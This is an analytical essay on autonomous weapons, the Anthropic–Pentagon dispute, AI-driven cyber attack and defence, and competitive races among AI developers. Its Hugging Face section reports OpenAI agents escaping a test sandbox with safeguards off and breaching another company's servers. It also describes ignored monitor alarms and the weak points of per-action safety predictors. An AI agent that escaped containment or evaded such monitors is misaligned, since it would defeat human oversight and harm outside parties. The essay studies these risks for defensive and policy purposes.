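The best-known hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It estimates that 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed under manual control and 70 to 80 percent with autonomous guidance. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if the manual rate is near 20 percent, since the midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold one.

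These ranges look more like field estimates than results from a trial of both kinds of drone against the same targets. The gain seems to come partly from helping unskilled pilots, since CSIS says the software reduces the need for skill as well as for a stable link.

Guidance would be worth buying even if it raised the success rate much less. Suppose a drone costs $500 and guidance adds $200 (both figures are invented). At a 15 percent success rate, the manual drone costs about $3,300 per successful attack, compared with about $930 for a guided drone at 75 percent. The guided drone is cheaper as long as its success rate is above 21 percent.

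Breaking Defense (2025) put AI-guided drones at about 0.5 percent of the total in early 2025 and reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described both sides as adding limited functions such as target locking on the way to fuller autonomy. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reported that by July 2026 Ukraine was using large numbers of strike drones that fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on their targets semi-autonomously.

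### A cable that keeps the pilot

Fibre-optic control solves the same problem without giving the weapon more autonomy. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands. Jammers can't block this link, and the drone sends no radio signal for the enemy to detect. The pilot gets a clear picture until impact and can turn the drone away at the last moment. Russia began using these drones widely in 2024, notably against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region, and Ukraine soon followed.

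The spool on a fibre-optic drone adds weight, which leaves less capacity for explosives, and the fibre can snag or break. Typical early models reached 10 to 20 kilometres, enough for attacks near the front but not for strikes 200 kilometres behind it. Each drone also occupies a pilot for the whole flight, so an army short of pilots still has a reason to want autonomy.

Both armies' heavy use of fibre-optic drones is good evidence that jamming alone doesn't force them to let weapons choose targets. The pressure to do so is much stronger when a drone loses its link before anyone has seen a target, because it then has to find one itself or come back.

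Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars on its own since the 1990s. It flies to an area, searches for their signals and dives onto one. Radar signals are distinctive, and civilians seldom operate air defence radars. Trucks are much harder to target correctly, because recognising a truck doesn't show whose it is or what it carries. CSIS reports that recognition software works at an average range of 1 kilometre in combat, and that users need to keep updating it as the enemy changes camouflage.

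### Seconds to decide

Missile defence requires autonomy in target selection too. If a missile flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away, the crew has about 83 seconds, which is enough to approve a shot. If 20 missiles arrive together, the crew has about four seconds for each.

A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers its last 2 kilometres in less than seven seconds, so warships carry systems that can fire without human approval. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, a last line of defence, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. With the larger Aegis system, a captain can set rules in advance for which kinds of target it may engage automatically and which require approval.

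These systems defend a small area against objects that usually look very different from civilian traffic, and the crew stays on the loop and can switch them off. In effect, the captain decides in advance to attack a whole class of targets.

Automated air defence systems can misclassify their targets. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training hadn't concentrated on spotting false alarms. Ten days later another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery had tracked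 a missile that didn't exist, and that the system fired automatically when the crew made the launchers ready.

A person approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado, so only the shot that killed the Navy pilot was fully delegated to the software. Both resulted from trust in the software. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to rely on them. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft. The board recommended involving operators more.

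People also make fatal mistakes under the same time pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending toward them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it as climbing.

The table shows who performs each function.

| Situation | Navigation | Target selection | Decision to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic drone | Person | Person | Person |
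| Link fails after the pilot marks a target | Software | Person | Person |
| Link fails before anyone sees a target | Software | Software | Person in general terms, software in each case |
| Missiles arrive too fast for approval | Software | Software | Rules set in advance, with a person watching |

Human Rights Watch and its allies define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets through sensor processing rather than human input (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). This definition covers the last two situations. The hit rates from Ukraine mostly concern cases where the link fails after the pilot has marked a target, so they are weak evidence for weapons that find and select targets without a human.

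### Why commanders hold back

A commander needs to know what a weapon will do, especially when friendly troops are nearby. A confused pilot makes one bad attack, but a software fault shared by 100 drones can cause 100 bad attacks before anyone notices. Scharre therefore assesses an autonomous weapon by how much damage it could do before a person regained control, as well as by how often it fails. By the first measure, a drone that homes in on a target for 20 seconds is far safer than one that searches for six hours.

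Escalation is a related danger. If two navies let their patrol boats return fire automatically, a sensor fault could start a battle that neither government wanted. Scharre compares this to a stock market flash crash, but points out that exchanges can halt trading, while opposing armies have no outside authority to stop them.

The law of armed conflict doesn't ban autonomous weapons in general, but it requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. A commander can judge these things fairly well for a known truck in the next 20 seconds, but would find it much harder for a whole district over six hours, because a school may let out in that time.

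American policy follows a similar logic. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

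The directive exempts several groups of weapons from this senior review. One group is semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, so ordinary terminal guidance is exempt. Another is supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for an operator to approve each response. The Pentagon can therefore respond to much of the pressure from jamming and speed without submitting weapons that search for their own targets to review.

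These rules may soon loosen, if they haven't already. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a version that compressed testing or limited human judgement.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

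In early 2026 the Pentagon also demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on the department's use of its Claude models and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a department spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons.

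In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He objected that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough, and offered to help make it more reliable. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limit than about whether autonomy has military value.

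On 3 March Hegseth formally found Claude to be a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered its removal within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in defence work. In August a federal court in California overturned a designation under one law, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the exclusion under another. According to National Law Review, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product within the meaning of the law by training restrictions into it, even without bad intent. The dissenting judge warned that the government could treat any contractor that enforced unwelcome restrictions the same way.

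The ruling isn't final. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

This shows that a government can create commercial pressure toward autonomy before it has any stated plan to use it, though it is not evidence that autonomous weapons fight better. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already adopted a policy of requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use", which gives an advantage to vendors that set no limits of their own.

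### Two more years of talks

International law is unlikely to settle the question of autonomous weapons soon. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva and agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them, and that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block rules that most others support.

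Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group can still recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported treaty negotiations in a UN vote a month earlier. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States and Russia joined neither of those agreements.

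### Is autonomy inevitable?

Some argue that autonomous weapons are inevitable because jamming and the need for speed give them an advantage, so no army can do without them once a rival has them. In *Army of None*, Scharre accepts much of the claim about advantage. He treats lost communications and the need for speed as the main reasons to remove the operator, but he expects people and machines together to do better in most other situations.

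Scharre also finds that restraint has a mixed record. Armies largely avoided poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War, but earlier limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed. Bans last longer when a weapon seems horrific, brings little military advantage and is easy to define. Terminal guidance does badly on all three counts. It is hardly more horrific than a piloted drone, it is useful, and it is hard to define because a software update could turn a drone that follows a marked truck into one that searches for trucks. Scharre sees more hope for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Militaries need these weapons less, since defences such as a ship's only have to shoot at missiles and aircraft.

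Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay are more sceptical in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that as AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable. Machines can replace people where data are plentiful and everyone agrees on the goal, but in war the enemy corrupts the data on purpose, and people disagree about which risks and losses are acceptable. An army that automates more may therefore need more people to interpret information and set priorities.

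This objection is strong against autonomous command but weak against terminal guidance, since "keep following this truck" is a clear goal and a video camera provides plenty of data. The article also predates today's language models, which can handle vague instructions much better than earlier software. But the enemy can still place decoys, and better models don't settle how many civilian deaths are acceptable when destroying a bridge.

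The inevitability claim is therefore most convincing for terminal guidance and close-in missile defence, which armies already use. It is much less certain for weapons that search for targets over a wide area, because the advantage is harder to measure there and mistakes are harder to stop.

### From the drone to the headquarters

Faster weapons could still create pressure to use AI in command. Suppose an army takes 5 minutes to find a target, 30 minutes to plan and approve the strike, and 5 minutes to reach the target. Drones that halve the time for finding and reaching it would shorten the 40-minute process by only 5 minutes. Planning and approval at headquarters is the slowest step, and it limits the gain from faster drones, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

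A tool can remove most of that delay. If software drafts the plan and cuts the headquarters' share from 30 minutes to 10, the whole process takes 20 minutes. If an officer's approval takes 2 of those 10 minutes, removing it shortens the process by only another 10 percent. An agent that commands without approval would add little here, though it would add more against missiles or in cyber defence. When planning an operation takes days, a few minutes for approval hardly matter.

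The Pentagon wants more AI in headquarters. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications", according to a CNBC interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, but Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes it as still a concept. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by October 2027 and seems to be focusing on fitting autonomous systems into the existing services. Michael's complaint and Hegseth's plans suggest demand for AI that assists commanders rather than replaces them.

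Weapons rules may miss a shift in decision-making from people to software. CSIS argues that regulators should treat the software that connects finding, choosing and striking targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise a person could fly every drone while software chose nearly every target. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to check each target independently. If the magazine's account is accurate, people approved every strike, so Lavender was only a tool, but officers who spent 20 seconds on a target could have checked very little.

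## Can bounded systems defend against autonomous agents?

Criminals, hostile states or careless developers could turn autonomous agents against a country that uses AI mainly as a tool. If only agents can stop these attacks, that country would have to build its own. Even Bengio and colleagues, who favour non-agentic AI, write that humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, because treaties can reduce that danger but not remove it.

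Cyber defence is the best test of this argument because agents already break into computer networks. Suppose the wholesaler's payment software has a flaw that exposes its bank details. Defenders have to find the flaw, repair it, detect any intruder who uses it, and respond, for example by suspending the account the intruder has taken over. They can do the first two jobs before an attack, but they have to do the other two during it.

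### Attacks on undefended networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

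These targets were easy because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that nobody can yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones. AISI planned to add active defences to its simulations, but its blog listed no results from such tests by late October.

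Defenders get many chances to notice a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 percent chance of alerting somebody, an attacker would get through unnoticed 19 percent of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, though, since an alarm that misses one step may miss similar steps.

### Finding and repairing flaws

In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI also compared three ways of using AI to find flaws in a copy of its own research platform. In one, a model read the source code and reported problems. In another, an agent probed the system by itself. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

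The autonomous agent and the supervised model found the same serious flaw, which took five steps to exploit and which routine review would probably have missed. One model found it for less than £150. Reading the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time, because experienced engineers had to sort the real problems from many exaggerated or mistaken ones. This was one two-week exercise, but it suggests that a person using AI can match an agent at finding flaws, at least in a single system.

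Society has far more software than experts can examine this way. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could do the work without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11.

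The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge chose their own steps, but they were bounded because they could only work on copies of the code and submit patches. The software's owners could still decide what to install. This matters because a patch can close a security hole but break something else. CyberStrike, a benchmark Turing (2026) released in August, accepts a patch only if legitimate work can continue afterwards.

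Defenders can also get a head start if developers give them strong models first. Anthropic, for example, limited Mythos Preview to a group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). The head start may be short. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions, perform about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

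A firm that takes three months to test and install a patch could still finish in time, with a person approving every step, if somebody found the flaw early enough. A hospital with equipment it can't update would gain much less. The head start also doesn't protect anyone from a developer's own unreleased models, as Hugging Face discovered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold answers to the test. OpenAI dates the breach of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that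 the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's automated detection worked, but staff didn't react quickly enough. The company uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with revealing the intrusion. According to the security company Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, the warning initially didn't get the staff's attention, and nobody had followed up on several days of blocked attempts. The agents gained administrator rights within 13 hours.

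Thirteen hours is long enough for a person to intervene, even though much of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes any day of the week.

OpenAI was slower. Axios reports that in May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, and that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that an outside researcher found signs of the agents probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. On 19 July, six days after the breach ended, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the breach. A rule that automatically stopped any test after such an alarm might have prevented the decision to let this one continue, which a faster defending agent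 wouldn't have done.

After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the attack and listed the passwords and keys it had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first had refused to help because their safety filters couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

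Hugging Face therefore needed capable AI, but only to read records and report on them, which a tool can do. Content restrictions on models hindered the defenders more than any limit on autonomy did.

### Covering every weakness at machine speed

Defenders have to protect every weak point because an attacker needs to find only one. Agents make this imbalance worse because they lose little when an attempt fails. Kaspersky suggests that an agent can try five hundred approaches where a human attacker might try five. Most of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, according to Forlini, but the rest were enough for the attack to succeed. If a firm has 1,000 machines and each has a 0.1 percent chance of missing an important patch, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is vulnerable.

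Attacks can also move too fast for people to respond. Rapid7, another security company, warns that many response routines assume there will be time between the stages of an attack. ZeroHunt, a security website, describes a theft in which an AI-driven attacker waited 48 minutes before using stolen login details and later copied a database in 113 seconds. A person could have acted during the 48-minute wait but would have had little chance of stopping the copying once it began.

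But the response in those two minutes can be very simple. Kaspersky notes that legitimate users rarely cause hundreds of failed logins on four systems within ten minutes, and suggests that software temporarily block or slow down anyone who does. Such software acts without approval, but it can do only this, under a rule people chose beforehand, much like a ship's missile defences.

Whether defensive software should act without human approval depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose a breach would cost €500,000, and blocking an account for an hour would prevent it but cost €50 in lost work. Blocking the account is then worthwhile if more than one alarm in 10,000 is real. Shutting down the whole company might cost €200,000, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a real attack is above 40 percent. Software can therefore take cheap, reversible steps on weak evidence and leave the expensive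 decisions to people, who will have more time to decide once the software has blocked the intruder.

Attackers can exploit such rules by deliberately triggering blocks that lock out staff, or evade the rules by moving slowly enough. Evoke Security argues that the burst of activity after a break-in is much easier to detect than the original flaw, but concedes that this assumes the agent hasn't learned to prioritise stealth over speed. When AISI ran an autonomous agent on its own platform, a basic commercial alarm system flagged nothing, although a more advanced one detected some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour.

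Decoys help detect attackers that try to avoid notice. SANS, a security training organisation, recommends planting fake passwords, accounts and servers, which agents can't easily distinguish from real ones. Staff have no reason to use a fake password, so a single attempt to use one is strong evidence of an intruder, and software can safely block the user at once.

### Defences that need no agent

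Some defences remove opportunities for attack in advance, so the attacker's speed doesn't matter. The strongest is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines of C code.

That cost has kept verification rare, but AI tools could lower it. A model can write a proof and ordinary software can check it, as with OpenAI's mathematical results in Lean, so nobody has to trust the model. But a proof covers only the properties in the specification. OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face login details that people had accidentally exposed on the internet, and even correct code would accept a valid password.

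Limited permissions reduce the damage when an attacker gets in. According to Kaspersky, a single store of secrets at Hugging Face held 136 keys, so anyone who opened it got them all. If each service could have read only the key it needed, breaking into one service would have exposed one key. OpenAI had a similar weakness. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets on the company's internal systems.

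Isolation keeps a compromised machine from reaching others. Kaspersky says Hugging Face lacked it on the servers that processed datasets from strangers. But isolation is hard to maintain when a system needs some outside contact to be useful. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that was supposed to give them controlled access to software packages.

Bengio and colleagues propose a further defence, a predictor that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. It would use the same non-agentic design they propose for scientific research. Given a rule such as "do not damage other people's systems", the predictor estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible meaning of the rule, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a fixed threshold. It doesn't choose what to do instead. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models for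 the job in the short term, though these aren't perfectly reliable.

Like other detectors that check one action at a time, the predictor can miss harm that builds up over many actions. If an agent makes 500 attempts and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, a threshold of 0.2 percent blocks none of them. Yet if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one attempt causes harm is about 39 percent. The predictor would therefore need a record of earlier actions, which other software would have to supply because the design has no memory.

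A predictor works best on the system that runs the agent. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but the models ran without those guardrails during the test. A hostile government could run an agent without a predictor. Its targets could still check requests that reach their own systems, but they would know much less about the agent's goals. Bengio and colleagues also say more research is needed on agents that hide their goals.

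### Detecting a new pathogen

Biological attacks leave more time for human judgement, even if an agent designs the pathogen. Suppose cases of a new disease double every three days. Waiting an hour for a scientist to check a warning raises the number of cases by about 1 percent, while waiting a week multiplies it by five.

A tool can do most of the work of detecting outbreaks early. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage, and software can pick out unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. A scientist then decides whether to order more tests or alert the authorities. The main difficulty is sampling enough places, because a laboratory that samples two cities won't detect an outbreak that starts in a third. Companies that make DNA to order can also compare each order with known dangerous sequences, but someone could still buy those sequences if even one supplier doesn't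 check.

Later steps take even longer, and faster design would hardly shorten them. In January 2020 Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, after trials involving tens of thousands of people.

### Speed, breadth and planning

Cyber defence needs speed mainly in the first minutes after an intrusion, which is also where the necessary actions are simplest.

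| Job | Main need | What people can decide | What software should do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Breadth | Which findings matter | Search code and test copies of systems |
| Repairing flaws | Breadth | Which patches to install | Write patches and check that normal work continues |
| Detecting an intrusion | Breadth and speed | Whether an unclear alert is real | Sort alerts and call someone |
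| Containing an intruder | Speed | The rules, in advance | Suspend accounts or disconnect servers |
| Investigating and recovering | Open-ended planning | What to shut down, rebuild and disclose | Read the records and suggest explanations |

Investigation and recovery are the hardest parts of defence to write rules for, because defenders don't know beforehand what the attacker will have done. People using AI tools managed both at Hugging Face. They might fail if agents attacked thousands of firms at once, because there are too few experts, or if an attacker got around each automatic block within seconds. In those cases, an agent that could plan its own defence might be worth the risk of giving it control of a network.

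It isn't clear that an autonomous defensive agent would work yet. SecurityBrief US reports on a benchmark by Simbian, a security vendor, in which current frontier models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders. A defensive agent would also need broad access to the network it protects, so an attacker who tricked it could do more damage than one who stole an ordinary employee's password. Firms can reduce their need for such an agent by fixing known flaws, separating their systems and making sure someone responds to alerts on nights and weekends.

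## Restraint when rivals deploy agents

A developer that sells only tools while its rivals are free to sell agents is practising unilateral restraint. Whether it can afford this depends on how much business it would lose to those rivals and how much its own agents would harm it.

### A game for two firms

Suppose two software firms each choose between deploying agents and holding back, with illustrative payoffs in millions of euros of yearly profit. If both hold back, each earns 10. If only one deploys, it takes customers from the other and earns 13, leaving the other with 2. If both deploy, they compete harder for the same customers and each earns 7. Each firm that deploys also expects to lose an amount d to accidents, lawsuits and damaged trust.

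| A firm's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 2 |
| It deploys | 13 − d | 7 − d |

If a rival holds back, deploying is the better choice when 13 − d is more than 10, so d must be below 3. If the rival deploys, deploying is the better choice when 7 − d is more than 2, so d must be below 5.

If d is below 3, each firm does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When d is 2, for example, both firms deploy and get 5 each, though they would get 10 each if both held back. If d is between 3 and 5, each firm holds back only if it expects the other to. If d is above 5, a firm does better by holding back even if the other deploys.

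In the middle range, a firm should hold back if it thinks its rival will hold back with a probability above (5 − d)/2. This threshold is 75 percent when d is 3.5 and 25 percent when d is 4.5, so firms that think their own agents are more dangerous need less trust in each other.

Better tools would make restraint easier. If a lone deployer earned only 11 and its restrained rival still earned 5, the two thresholds would fall from 3 and 5 to 1 and 2. Fines and liability also help by raising d, which counts only the deployer's own losses. If a firm's agents cause 8 in damage and the firm pays for a quarter of that, its d is 2.

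The game also assumes that a firm can avoid the danger by holding back. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, assumes the same, since its safe developers pay more and progress more slowly, while only the unsafe ones bear the risk. This assumption fits lawsuits over wrong payments, but not a disaster that hits everybody. If one deployer can cause such a disaster, a firm whose rival has already deployed gains little safety by holding back.

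### Race models and selection

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system is safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. A team's enmity, e, ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind a rival's safe victory, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

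Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one leads by Δ. Each team's level of precautions equals the chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If the leader's level is s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own to just under s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth almost s − Δ to that team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The other team will therefore overtake if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader must keep its precautions at or below that level to stay ahead. With no lead, neither team takes any precautions. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 70 percent, and halving the enmity cuts it to 40 percent.

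Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Openness between developers may therefore make a race more dangerous unless they have also agreed on limits.

People in a laboratory game respond to rivalry in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent. The study attributes unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to attitudes to risk alone. Company boards have more time and advice than these participants did, but they also face pressure from shareholders.

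Restraint becomes harder as the number of firms grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent with five developers and 12 percent with twenty.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition can produce the same result without anyone deciding to race. Developers make many systems with different features, and firms copy the ones that do best. He expects the most successful systems to be able to deceive people, seek power and pursue their goals by any means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, gives the example of AI systems that help build more intelligent but less interpretable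 successors, which reduces human control.

Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. If firms that use agents do 10 percent of an industry's business and grow 10 percent faster each year than the rest, they need about 23 years to reach half. If they grow 50 percent faster, they need between five and six years.

Hendrycks's argument is convincing for autonomy wherever autonomy is profitable. It is less convincing for deception, because customers don't want software that deceives them and will replace it if they notice. Courts and regulators also help decide which systems succeed. Aviation regulators, for example, have so far kept a second pilot in every airliner despite the cost. Hendrycks thinks that careful people can still make AI beneficial if they reduce the competitive pressure.

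### Competitive methods or coordination

Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, two alignment researchers, want safety methods to be competitive because developers and governments may fail to coordinate. Their best argument is that even a careless developer has little reason to refuse a method that puts it at almost no disadvantage, so no treaty is needed. If the disadvantage is large, nearly everyone has to take part, and each developer that joins increases the reward for staying out.

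Hubinger's *An Overview of 11 Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020) evaluates each proposal on both safety and competitiveness. One proposal, "microscope AI", would use a model as a tool. Developers would train it to make predictions and study what it had learned, and people would then use that knowledge. Hubinger's main doubt about the competitiveness of microscope AI is whether better-informed people could match AI systems that act for themselves.

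This position assumes that researchers can find methods in time that put developers at little competitive disadvantage. That may be impossible for a pure tool if the disadvantage comes from waiting for people, because the waiting is part of the design. Kokotajlo adds that at least one rival will probably cut corners that a careful developer won't. He thinks the gains may be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense competition on cost and performance.

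Other researchers and developers think that coordination, regulation or a lead over rivals can let developers bear a large safety tax. Their best argument is that racing may not be in a racer's own interest. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people overestimate the benefits of racing, that it increases several risks, and that it makes opponents more likely to race too. In the two-firm game, this would mean that d is larger than the firms think. If d is above 3, each firm will hold back as long as it is assured that the other will too.

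This position assumes that firms can check each other's behaviour and that an agreement covers everyone able to catch up. It may also assume that the leader's advantage lasts. A developer six months ahead can pause once for six months without falling behind, but a permanent handicap eventually erases its lead. Giving up agents is such a handicap if agents are much more profitable. A developer that progresses 10 percent more slowly than its rivals loses a six-month lead in five years, and one that progresses at half their speed loses it in one year.

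The two approaches are compatible, and Christiano supports both. A cheaper method makes an agreement easier to keep, because breaking it brings less profit.

### What developers gave up in 2026

| Step | What was given up | For how long | Whether rivals followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy, February | Nothing (it weakened a promise to pause) | No end date | OpenAI had already reserved a similar right |
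| OpenAI's pause, August | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks, or until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic paused some riskier training separately |
| Employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing by the companies | Not applicable | Amodei adopted the phrase |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Some secrecy, by admitting outside evaluators | Ongoing | OpenAI made the same promise |
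| OpenAI's pause, September | Training and tool use by its most capable models | Less than two weeks | No matching halt announced |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Open-ended | Rivals kept releasing models |
| White House accord, September | Nothing enforceable | Ongoing | Six companies signed together |
| US and China dialogue | No limits on AI development | Ongoing | Both governments joined |
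| Anthropic's delays, November | The start of its next large training run and some releases | At least six weeks for the training run | OpenAI proposed shared limits, but announced no matching delay |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under a new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both companies made their restraint depend on their rivals, which supports Christiano and Hubinger's worry.

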